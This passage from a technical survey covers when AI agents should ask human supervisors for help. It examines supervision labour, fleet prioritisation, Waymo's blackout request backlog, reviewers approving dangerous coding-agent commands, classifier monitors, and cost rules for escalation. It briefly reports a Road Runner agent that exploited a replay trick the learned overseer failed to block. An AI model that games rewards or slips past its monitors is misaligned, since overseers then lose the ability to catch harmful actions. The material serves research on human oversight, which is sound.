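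Caution achieves less when the agent has no supervisor to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can abstain but can't ask for help in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Its policy works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably elsewhere. If every input is far from familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out where its policy can be trusted, so no algorithm can bring the average shortfall per step down to zero.

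### Stopping at the first disagreement

An imitation agent usually has recordings from one setting and has to work in another. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves what such an agent can achieve if it may stop partway through a task. The agent has full recordings of an expert in a training environment, but its recordings from the new environment show only the states the same expert passed through, not the expert's actions. Similarly, dashcam footage from a new city shows where competent drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

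The agent consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. Let $\tau$ be the step at which it stops, $H$ the length of the task and $c_h$ the cost at step $h$. The agent is *complete* if it rarely stops in the training environment:

$$\Pr_{\text{train}}(\tau\le H)\le\epsilon$$

It is *sound* if, in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping is hardly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule:

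$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\sum_{h<\tau}c_h(\text{agent})-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\sum_{h<\tau}c_h(\text{expert})\le\epsilon$$

Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent that always stops immediately is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but possibly dangerous.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, first finds every policy in a given class that matches all the recorded actions. These include the expert's policy if it is in the class and is deterministic. One of the matching policies controls the agent, and a few others act as *validators*. The agent stops at the first state where any validator would choose a different action from the policy in control.

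If the agent used every consistent policy as a validator, it would always stop before departing from the expert. But a large class usually contains some policy that fits the recordings and differs from the agent's almost everywhere else, so the agent would stop constantly, even in ordinary training scenes missing from the recordings. It needs a small set of validators that still stops it in time, which is hard to choose because nobody knows which consistent policy is the expert's.

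A symmetry argument shows that a small set is enough. Suppose an opponent secretly draws the expert's policy at random from the consistent ones. The engineer draws $K$ validators in the same way, so there are $K+1$ independent draws from one distribution. Now follow a recorded route through the new environment and note where each of these policies first disagrees with the one in control. The agent stops too late only if the opponent's policy disagrees strictly before all the validators do. Any of the $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the first, so the chance of this is at most

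$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

With 19 validators, the chance of stopping late is at most 5%. The engineer doesn't know which distribution the opponent uses, but has a good reply to each one, so by the minimax theorem of game theory, a single random way of choosing validators works against all of them. The number of validators depends only on how often the engineer can accept stopping late, not on the length of the task or the number of policies in the class.

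SeqRejectron improves on the simple ensembles described earlier, whose members can all make the same mistake. It chooses its validators using routes from the new environment, so that on nearly all of those routes the validators disagree at least as early as any other policy that fits the data.

For deterministic policies, the data needed grows with $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many recordings. The length of the task doesn't by itself increase the data needed, provided that the agent uses one policy throughout and the total penalty in an episode has a fixed limit. Checking each step separately would multiply the required data by $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

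When the expert acts partly at random, one disagreement means little, so the agent adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. The proven guarantee is weaker in this case, as halving the error may take up to 32 times as many labelled recordings. Goel and colleagues show that no algorithm of this type can always do this with fewer than about eight times as many.

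The method tolerates some mismatch between the expert and the policy class. Suppose the best deterministic policy in the class departs from a deterministic expert in at most a fraction $\Delta$ of episodes in either environment. The bound on the error is then roughly $\sqrt\Delta$, even with unlimited data. If $\Delta$ is 1%, the bound is about 10%, ignoring constant factors.

Soundness does not account for what happens after the agent stops. An agent that halts a car in a motorway lane can be sound even if the car is then hit. Goel and colleagues address this with a second measure, in which the expert takes over when the agent stops and costs are counted over the whole episode. An agent that hands over a car already sliding towards a ditch does badly on this measure. They also prove a bound for this measure, but the bound assumes that the expert takes control immediately.

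Soundness also does not limit how often the agent stops in the new environment. If the states the expert visits there are entirely unlike those in the recordings, stopping immediately may be the only sound choice. Goel and colleagues can prove a limit on the stopping rate only when the two environments are similar enough.

The idea was tried in a simulated moon landing, where the recordings with actions came from still air and the new environment had wind and a stronger initial push. Each of the 20 trials used three validators and 30 recordings from each environment, and the expert took over when the agent stopped. As the threshold rose, handovers in still air fell quickly to almost none, while handovers in wind fell much more slowly. With a suitable threshold, the agent could detect the wind while rarely interrupting a landing in still air. But the validators were chosen with a quicker method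 than the one in the proof, so the trials illustrate the idea without testing the theorem.

### What each guarantee assumes

The results protect the agent under different conditions, so an engineer can't simply choose the one with the best bound.

| Result | Supervisor or expert | World | Similarity between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Follows a policy on the agent's list and may act at random | Never restarts, and responds the same way whoever acts | Not needed |
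| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Follows a fixed policy from a known class of limited complexity | Supplies spread-out inputs, or any inputs if the class is simple enough | Advice is nearly as safe in nearby situations, and the agent can measure distance |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible dynamics | As in the row above | Never restarts, and the next state is partly random unless the class is simple enough | Nearby advice must also lead to similar next states |
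| Goel and colleagues | Follows a policy in or near a known class, and appears in recordings from both environments | Can change in any way between training and use | Not needed |

The Bayesian agent doesn't need a notion of similarity because its models already predict what the supervisor would do in every situation, including new ones. Whether it asks when it should therefore depends entirely on its list of models. If every model on the list wrongly predicts that the supervisor would drive on through smoke, the agent drives on without asking. The distance-based agents would ask the first time they saw smoke, provided that their measure places smoke far from clear air, but they also ask in many harmless situations that only look new.

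SeqRejectron avoids both problems by using recordings from the place where the agent will work, so it suits a planned move to a new city better than a sudden change. If none of those recordings show smoke, the validators may not disagree about it in time.

The two papers on asking by distance judge the agent against the supervisor's own performance. If the supervisor is careless, the agent can meet that standard and still cause harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses should have a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

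## What human intervention costs and where it fails

The theorems about asking for help, and most of the handover rules, assume a supervisor who is available, answers quickly and chooses well. In practice, people have to be paid to watch, they need time to react, and they make mistakes. The labour alone can be a problem, because the amount needed may grow as the agent gets safer.

### The labour of watching for rare disasters

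*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much human time it takes to keep a learning agent from ever causing a catastrophe. The agents learned Atari games by trial and error, and the researchers declared certain events catastrophic, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each dangerous action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the watching.

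The person's total time $C$ is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The job was this short only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, a human would have had to watch non-stop for about 110 days, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts, to collect the same 120 examples.

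Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from. They assumed that an agent would need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. The estimate reflects how slowly agents learned in 2017, and an agent that explored faster would need less supervision. But Saunders and colleagues point out that faster learning can also increase the human time required, because the agent soon stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs as training examples.

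### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

Each person can help several robots, which reduces the labour. Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. It is harder to establish how much work each vehicle creates. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

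When robots outnumber supervisors, a system must decide which robots get help first. *Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues, studies this problem for $N$ robots that share one policy and $M$ supervisors who can each help one robot at a time. At every step, a computer gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that isn't already being helped. The supervisor must stay for a minimum number of steps, which prevents rapid switching. Supervisors either steer a robot for a while or, if it has fallen over or dropped its object, perform a *hard reset*, which only a person can do.

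The priority rules differ in which robots they put first.

| Rule | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Only robots that need a hard reset |
| Random | Robots picked by chance |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Uncertain robots, then those that need a reset |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots that are uncertain or likely to fail their task, then those that need a reset |
| C.U.R. | Robots that need a reset, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of needing a reset |

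C.U.R., which Hoque and colleagues introduced, makes an exception at the start of training and leaves failed robots idle for a while, so that supervisors can teach the policy instead of resetting robots that will soon fail again.

To compare the rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the return on human effort, or ROHE. If $r_t$ is the fleet's total reward at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the number of supervisors at work, then

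$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1+\sum_t h_t}\right]$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The experiments gave a reward of 1 for each completed task and counted human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 2,000 tasks and use 5,000 steps of human time. The ROHE is then $0.1\times2000/51$, or about 3.9. Completing the same tasks with half the human time would raise it to about 7.7.

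In simulation, with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, C.U.R. had the highest ROHE on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the other rules. Its advantage was smallest on the task of turning a cube with a robot hand. Hoque and colleagues suspect that this task was too hard for the policy, so a robot that was reset promptly was likely to drop the cube again.

C.U.R. also came first in a test with four real robot arms and two remote human supervisors, but only by a small margin. The arms had to push a block to a target, and two pushes were often equally good. The supervisors didn't always choose the same one, which made the policy look uncertain where it needed no help.

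These results leave out some of the burden of real supervision. Hoque and colleagues assumed that supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, so the switching delay in the burden formula is zero. ROHE measures output relative to human time, so it is a poor guide to safety. A broken robot lowers the score only through lost work and reset time.

### When every agent asks at once

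Priority rules determine which requests wait, but they don't add supervisors. Suppose 100 cars share five supervisors, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The supervisors are busy a third of the time. If the requests arrive at random, only about 3% have to wait.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail and all 100 cars request help in the same minute. The supervisors can answer five cars a minute, so the last five wait 19 minutes and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. If each car also reaches another junction with failed lights after five minutes of driving, the queue never clears. Each car then gets one answer every 20 minutes, so it drives for 5 minutes and stands still for 15. Avoiding the queue would take at least 17 supervisors, more than three times as many as were enough the day before.

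Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion.

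Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not measure how often cars were waiting for an answer.

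The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars probably counts stops instead of cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. City dispatchers called Waymo's phone line for emergency services 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

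Waymo adopted the rule of asking for confirmation early on as a precaution, and it worked in smaller power cuts. The rule was reasonable for a single car, but it failed when one event made many cars uncertain about the same thing. An imitation agent that defers to a human could fail in the same way, because every copy of its policy is likely to find the same states unfamiliar.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The company's product director told the city that, with that information, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). One message can therefore replace hundreds of answers, but a mistaken message would affect every car that received it.

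### Taking over in time

Even a supervisor who is free when the request arrives needs time to understand the scene and act. The 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong is close to a best case, because the person was already watching a slowed-down game for one known danger. A car at 108 kilometres per hour covers 24 metres in that time.

Suppose a driver who has been reading takes five seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake. At the same speed, the car travels 150 metres before it starts to slow down and, if it brakes at 5 m/s², another 90 metres before it stops. The agent would have to ask for help at least 240 metres before the hazard. For a remote supervisor, network delay adds to this distance. Senator Markey's office questioned the seven companies and found that the delay varied between them. It concluded that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was safe.

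In some situations, a human who waits until a catastrophe is imminent cannot prevent it. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, a supervisor would have to know the game well enough to recognise that error when it happened.

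An agent doesn't have to call a person who watches it continuously, but that person has to stay alert when nothing is happening. A supervisor watching the careful Pong agent would see one attempted catastrophe in about 22 hours. Hoque and colleagues cite fatigue as one reason why human-gated methods don't suit large fleets or long periods of work.

### What an early takeover teaches the agent

Reacting takes time, so a sensible supervisor intervenes early. This is safer, but it makes the intervention harder to learn from. If a driver takes the wheel two seconds before the car would reach a wall, nobody finds out whether the agent would have turned in time. The driver may have prevented a crash, interrupted a turn that was going well, or disliked the jerky steering. The recording could look the same in all three cases.

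Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, developed a method, EIL, that learns from the timing of takeovers as well as from the expert's actions. HG-DAgger trains only on what the human does while in control. EIL also assumes that the agent's actions were good enough for as long as the expert left it alone, and that the last few before a takeover were bad. It trains a cost score $Q$ so that

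$$Q(s,a)\le B\ \text{ for good-enough actions},\qquad Q(s,a)>B\ \text{ for bad ones}$$

where $B$ is a fixed cut-off. During a takeover, the expert's action should also score lower than every alternative. The agent then always picks the action with the lowest score.

The engineer has to decide how many of the actions before a takeover to count as bad. In tests with a model car, Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. This counts some good actions as bad if the expert takes over too early, and may miss the real mistake if the expert is slow.

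One simulated experiment used a program as the expert and varied how readily it intervened. An expert that intervened at the slightest flaw did more work and kept the agent out of states it could have learned from, while one that rarely intervened taught it too little. The agent learned best from an expert between these extremes.

They then trained the real car to take a sharp corner, with a human expert. EIL needed 311 expert actions before the car consistently avoided collisions, and HG-DAgger needed 223. But after 24 rounds of training, HG-DAgger's steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. The test covered only one corner and one type of car, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

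EIL and HG-DAgger both depend on a consistent expert. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an expert program that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. Both methods learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human supervisor could have the same effect.

### Approving without checking

Coding agents provide much of the recent data on how people respond to frequent requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It also reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

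A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people review badly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The difference in approval rates between plans and commands is also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. To measure how well people review, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

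This gap is striking, but the company used the study to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

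People who carefully review one part of an agent's work may still approve other parts without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

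Experienced users seem to replace approval with occasional intervention. Blockchain News, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them use it in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. These users have moved from a robot-gated system towards a human-gated one. The rise in interruptions suggests they are still paying attention, but the figures don't measure how many dangerous actions they miss.

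### When the supervisor is wrong

Sometimes the supervisor can't give a good answer because the request lacks the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look routine, but the user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval fails overall.

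Attentive experts also make mistakes. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, an early Blocker failed after about 16 million frames. The agent had found a spot at the top of the screen where dying let it replay an easy level for more points, and the Blocker didn't stop it. The researchers checked the 20,000 training frames and found errors in the labels. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

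An agent could in principle refuse bad advice. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff. His office doubts this, citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle. Simple checks, such as refusing to drive into a detected obstacle, may catch some bad instructions. But an agent that asks because it doesn't understand the scene has little basis for judging the answer.

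### Asking fewer and better questions

Some of this burden comes from how agents ask for help, and engineers can reduce it. They can combine requests that have the same cause, as Waymo now does for regional power cuts, or let reviews wait. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could block a suspicious action and send it to a person to judge later, so nobody has to be ready to take control. This works for a coding agent that can carry on with something else, but a car in the middle of a junction needs an answer immediately.

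A supervisor could also rest while the agent is far from danger and return when it approaches a new or risky area. But the rule that calls the supervisor back has to catch every new danger, which is the detection problem again.

An automated check can handle routine approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

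Adding human review after the classifier would have helped little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few selected requests might do better because they would be less fatigued. The experiment didn't test this, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

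An agent can also learn from each answer so that it doesn't need to ask again. In Fleet-DAgger's simulations, ROHE rose over time as the shared policy improved, because a correction to one robot helped all the others. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, though a human can still take over if necessary.

A learned overseer can also meet unfamiliar states, as the Road Runner Blocker did. The agent it watches keeps changing, and an agent trained to earn reward may find situations where the overseer is wrong. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest bringing the human back to watch for further periods as the agent's behaviour changes, so a learned overseer reduces human labour but does not eliminate it.

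## Choosing between the fallbacks

Asking a human takes time and labour, and the answer is sometimes wrong, but following the model or acting at random is also risky. An engineer can compare the fallbacks by estimating the total harm and work each would cause on average.

### Chow's rule for declining to answer

Chow worked out an early version of this calculation for programs that sort inputs into classes and can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out his 1970 rule for two classes. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of $c$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an average penalty of $1-p$, so the program should answer only if $p>1-c$. If $c=0.2$, it should answer only when $p$ is above 80%. It doesn't need an exact estimate of $p$, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

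*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the rule to language-model agents that either carry out a decision or hand it to a human. If the penalty is $c_\ell$ for using the human's time and $c_w$ for a mistake, the agent should hand the human any decision when its confidence is below $1-c_\ell/c_w$. If answering takes five minutes and repairing a mistake takes 100, the threshold is 95%. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for declining can differ from case to case, which would suit a supervisor who is harder to reach at night.

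### Adding a fallible supervisor and a delay

These rules treat the downside of asking as known in advance. For a robot, that downside depends partly on the stakes, because the supervisor can also choose a harmful action and something can go wrong while the robot waits.

Let $e$ be the chance that the learned model picks a wrong action in an unfamiliar state, $m$ the chance that the supervisor does, and $h$ the chance that a wrong action causes harm of size $C$. Asking takes human time valued at $q$, and the wait causes the same harm with probability $d$. For example, take $e=0.3$, $m=0.02$, $h=0.1$, $C=10{,}000$, $q=5$ and $d=0.001$, and suppose one in four actions is good.

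| Fallback | Expected cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | $ehC$ | 300 |
| Act at random | $0.75\,hC$ | 750 |
| Ask the supervisor | $q+(mh+d)C$ | 35 |

The 35 for asking a human consists of 5 for the supervisor's time, 20 for the supervisor's mistakes and 10 for the wait. Acting at random would be better than following the model only if the model erred more than 75% of the time, which is the error rate of random guessing.

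Asking is cheaper than following the model when

$$e>m+\frac{d}{h}+\frac{q}{hC}$$

With these numbers, the agent should ask the supervisor when its model errs more than 3.5% of the time. If the supervisor is perfect, answers instantly and every wrong action does harm, the condition becomes $e>q/C$, which is Chow's rule.

If the stakes are low, with $C$ below about 185, the supervisor prevents too little harm to justify the interruption. Raising $C$ lowers the threshold, but never to 3%, because the harm from the supervisor's mistakes and from the wait also grows with $C$. A wait that caused harm more than 2.75% of the time would by itself make following the model the better choice, even though the model errs 15 times as often as the supervisor. In a car at speed, waiting could easily be that dangerous.

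The same calculation applies to the other two fallbacks. Returning to a familiar state takes time and may cause harm on the way. If the lost time counts as 2 and the risk of harm is 0.05%, the expected loss is 7. The loss from stopping is the unfinished work, say 20, plus any expected harm from the machine standing still. An arm above an empty table may pose no risk, so stopping it has a lower expected loss than asking. On a road, a 1% risk would raise the expected loss from stopping to 120. On these figures, an agent with a safe route back should take it, as RECO does.

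### When the agent misjudges its own errors

$e$ is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because an agent has little evidence about its own reliability in states unlike its data. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed that the program knows the true probabilities, and Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule does badly when the estimates are far off. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of a systematic error in the agent's confidence.

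In the example, overconfidence leads to a larger loss than underconfidence. An agent whose model errs 30% of the time, but that estimates 3%, expects to lose 30 by following the model. That is less than the loss of 35 from asking, so it follows the model and loses 300 on average. An agent whose model errs 1% of the time, but that estimates 30%, asks and loses 35, when following the model would have lost 10 on average. Overconfidence adds 265 to the average loss, while underconfidence adds 25. When harm is severe and supervisors are available, an uncertain estimate of $e$ is therefore a reason to ask.

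Engineers can also choose the threshold from data on past cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system for moderating online content, in which a second model predicts whether a language model's decision is correct. The threshold for human review is set to minimize the total cost of reviewers' pay and missed errors on held-out cases. This corrects for a model that is always too confident, but only if future cases resemble the held-out ones, and unfamiliar states may not.

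### The cost of an imperfect detector

So far, we have assumed that the agent can always tell when a state is unfamiliar. In practice, it relies on an imperfect detector. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps occur in unfamiliar states, and that the detector flags 80% of those steps and 5% of the others. Suppose also that the agent does no harm in familiar states, whether or not it asks a human.

The agent asks a human in 8 unfamiliar states, with a loss of 35 each, and follows its model in the other 2, with a loss of 300 each. It also raises about 50 false alarms, each of which wastes 5 in human time. The total loss is about 1,128. It would be 3,000 if the agent never asked and 5,300 if it asked at every step, mostly because of unnecessary questions. With a perfect detector, it would be 350.

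The detector is worth having even though only about one request in seven comes from an unfamiliar state. Catching one more unfamiliar state saves 265, enough to offset 53 false alarms. But the result depends on how common unfamiliar states are. If only 1 step in 1,000 were unfamiliar, using the same detector would cost about 338, compared with 300 for never asking. As an agent improves and meets fewer states it can't handle, a detector that was once worthwhile can start to cost more than it saves unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

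### The trade-off between safety and autonomy

Lowering the detector's threshold makes the agent safer but less autonomous. Engineers can plot this tradeoff as a curve, with the query rate on the horizontal axis and the harm or number of failures on the vertical axis. In the example, harm falls from 3,000 for an agent that never asks to 300 for one that always asks. The remaining harm comes from the supervisor's mistakes and the time spent waiting for answers.

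If the agent asks at random moments, the harm falls in a straight line between those two points. The detector in the example asks on 5.75% of steps and reduces the harm to 840, while random requests at the same rate would reduce it only to about 2,845. With a good trigger, the harm drops steeply at first and then levels off, because the first requests go to the most dangerous states. The threshold is worth lowering further as long as each extra request prevents enough harm to justify the human time it takes.

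The curve also lets engineers compare two triggers. If one leads to fewer failures at every query rate, it is better regardless of how much a supervisor's time is worth.

More intervention doesn't always reduce failures. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) tests automated guidance that is given to language-model agents when their uncertainty suggests they need it. Extending the guidance to every run lowered the benefit in 9 of 12 settings. On the AppWorld benchmark, guiding every run at a fixed step helped one model but lowered another's score by 9.9 points. The study involved no human supervisors, but one who interrupts work that is going well might have a similar effect.

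### Why a rule for one step misjudges a whole task

The calculation above treats each step separately, which can make an agent ask too rarely. Suppose that each of the next 20 steps carries an expected harm of 1 and that a handover imposes a burden of 5 on the same scale. An agent that compares 5 with 1 at every step never asks. But if the supervisor takes over for all 20 steps, and the extra work adds 0.2 per step, the handover imposes a total burden of 9 and prevents harm of 20.

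An agent that follows a one-step rule can also ask for help too late. Driving into a narrow passage may do no immediate harm but leave a robot with no room to turn. To account for this, $C$ has to include everything the action makes more likely later, as the quantity $u$ does in the bound Ross and colleagues proved for DAgger.

In other cases, the rule makes the agent ask too early. Suppose a robot is looking for a cup that could be in either of two drawers. If opening a drawer carries a penalty of 1 and asking carries a penalty of 5, searching for the cup carries an average penalty of 1.5, so the robot should search. A rule that counts opening the wrong drawer as a failure would make it ask anyway.

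Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice as an *optimal-stopping problem*, in which an agent can hand over now or continue and keep the option of handing over later. The solution works backwards from the end of the task. If $b$ is the agent's estimated chance of success, $D_t$ the cost of handing over at step $t$ and $k$ the cost of one more step, the calculation has the general form

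$$V_t(b)=\min\{D_t,\; k+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b')]\}$$

where $b'$ is the estimate after the next step and $V_t$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. Shaikh proves that, under an assumption about how the signals of success relate to one another, the agent should hand over whenever $b$ is below a threshold that changes during the task. He also proves that the excess cost depends on how well the estimate matches the agent's real chance of success, and he identifies confident mistakes as the main danger.

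### When random requests match a detector

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how an agent's performance in the video game CoinRun varied with how often it asked for help. The agent had learned by reinforcement instead of imitation, but it faced the same decision about when to ask. The coin was always at the far right in training, so the agent learned to run right and ignored the coin when test levels put it elsewhere. The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that supplied a single action whenever the first agent asked.

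Five triggers for asking for help used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin. A detector for unusual images worked slightly better, and it improved further when applied to the agent's internal features instead of the images.

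Asking for help at random moments beat all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the novelty detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because many of the random requests came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. When there is only one decision, a random request is useful only if it happens to fall on a dangerous state, but in a sequence of decisions, one early answer can improve everything that follows.

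Better timing would have helped a great deal. The researchers trained two further triggers on the test levels, which an engineer usually can't do, and both outperformed every other method and even the mentor playing alone. One took the game image as input. With it, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal features, and with it the agent asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). This trigger had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often lay. Running right had been enough in training, so the agent had apparently learned to ignore the coin, leaving no information about it in the features for the trigger to use.

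Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale and put a price on each request. On their benchmark, YRC-Bench, an agent that asks at step $t$ scores

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is the price, from 0 to 1. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1. At $\alpha=0.4$, an agent that earns 9 points and asks 25 times scores 8, while one that leaves everything to the expert scores 6. Because the right price varies between users, the final score combines results over the whole range of $\alpha$.

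Danesh and colleagues tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random, at a frequency tuned beforehand, was among the most successful. Methods that used the agent's confidence to decide when to ask did significantly better than a novelty detector in 10 environments.

The agent could not practise with the expert before the test, so Danesh and colleagues tuned each trigger in the agent's training environment, with the agent standing in for the expert and a half-trained copy standing in for the agent. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build suitable stand-ins. Tuning on the real test conditions added little in most cases.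 Replacing the simple triggers with a neural network trained on the test conditions improved results substantially in 10 environments, so the main limitation seems to be that a threshold on a single score is too crude.

The experts in both studies were programs that answered instantly, one step at a time. Asking at random would be less attractive with human experts, since each request interrupts someone. The results still set a useful minimum standard, because a detector isn't worth building if it does no better than asking at random at the same query rate.

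### Supervisors with blind spots of their own

The cost formula uses a single number for $m$, but a supervisor may be reliable in some states and poor in others. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, designed a hand-off rule for this case. In their driving example, the agent trained in a simulator without ambulances, while the human had little practice near lorries. The rule predicts the blind spots of the agent and the human with a separate model for each, and gives control to the agent or the human, whichever has the lower predicted chance of a serious mistake. If asking is free and instant, the hand-off rule is the cost rule with $e$ and $m$ estimated separately in each state.

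The two models learn from states where the agent and the human would act differently. If the human seems to be reacting to a feature that the agent ignores, the method labels the state a blind spot of the agent. Otherwise, it treats the difference as a human mistake. It finds the human's blind spots in the simulator, using the agent's estimates of how much worse the human's likely action would be.

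In the driving task and a game of catching fruit, the rule did almost as well as one trained directly in the test environment, and much better than either the agent or the human alone. When the human also made random errors, the rule gave the agent more control, and performance fell less than under the alternatives.

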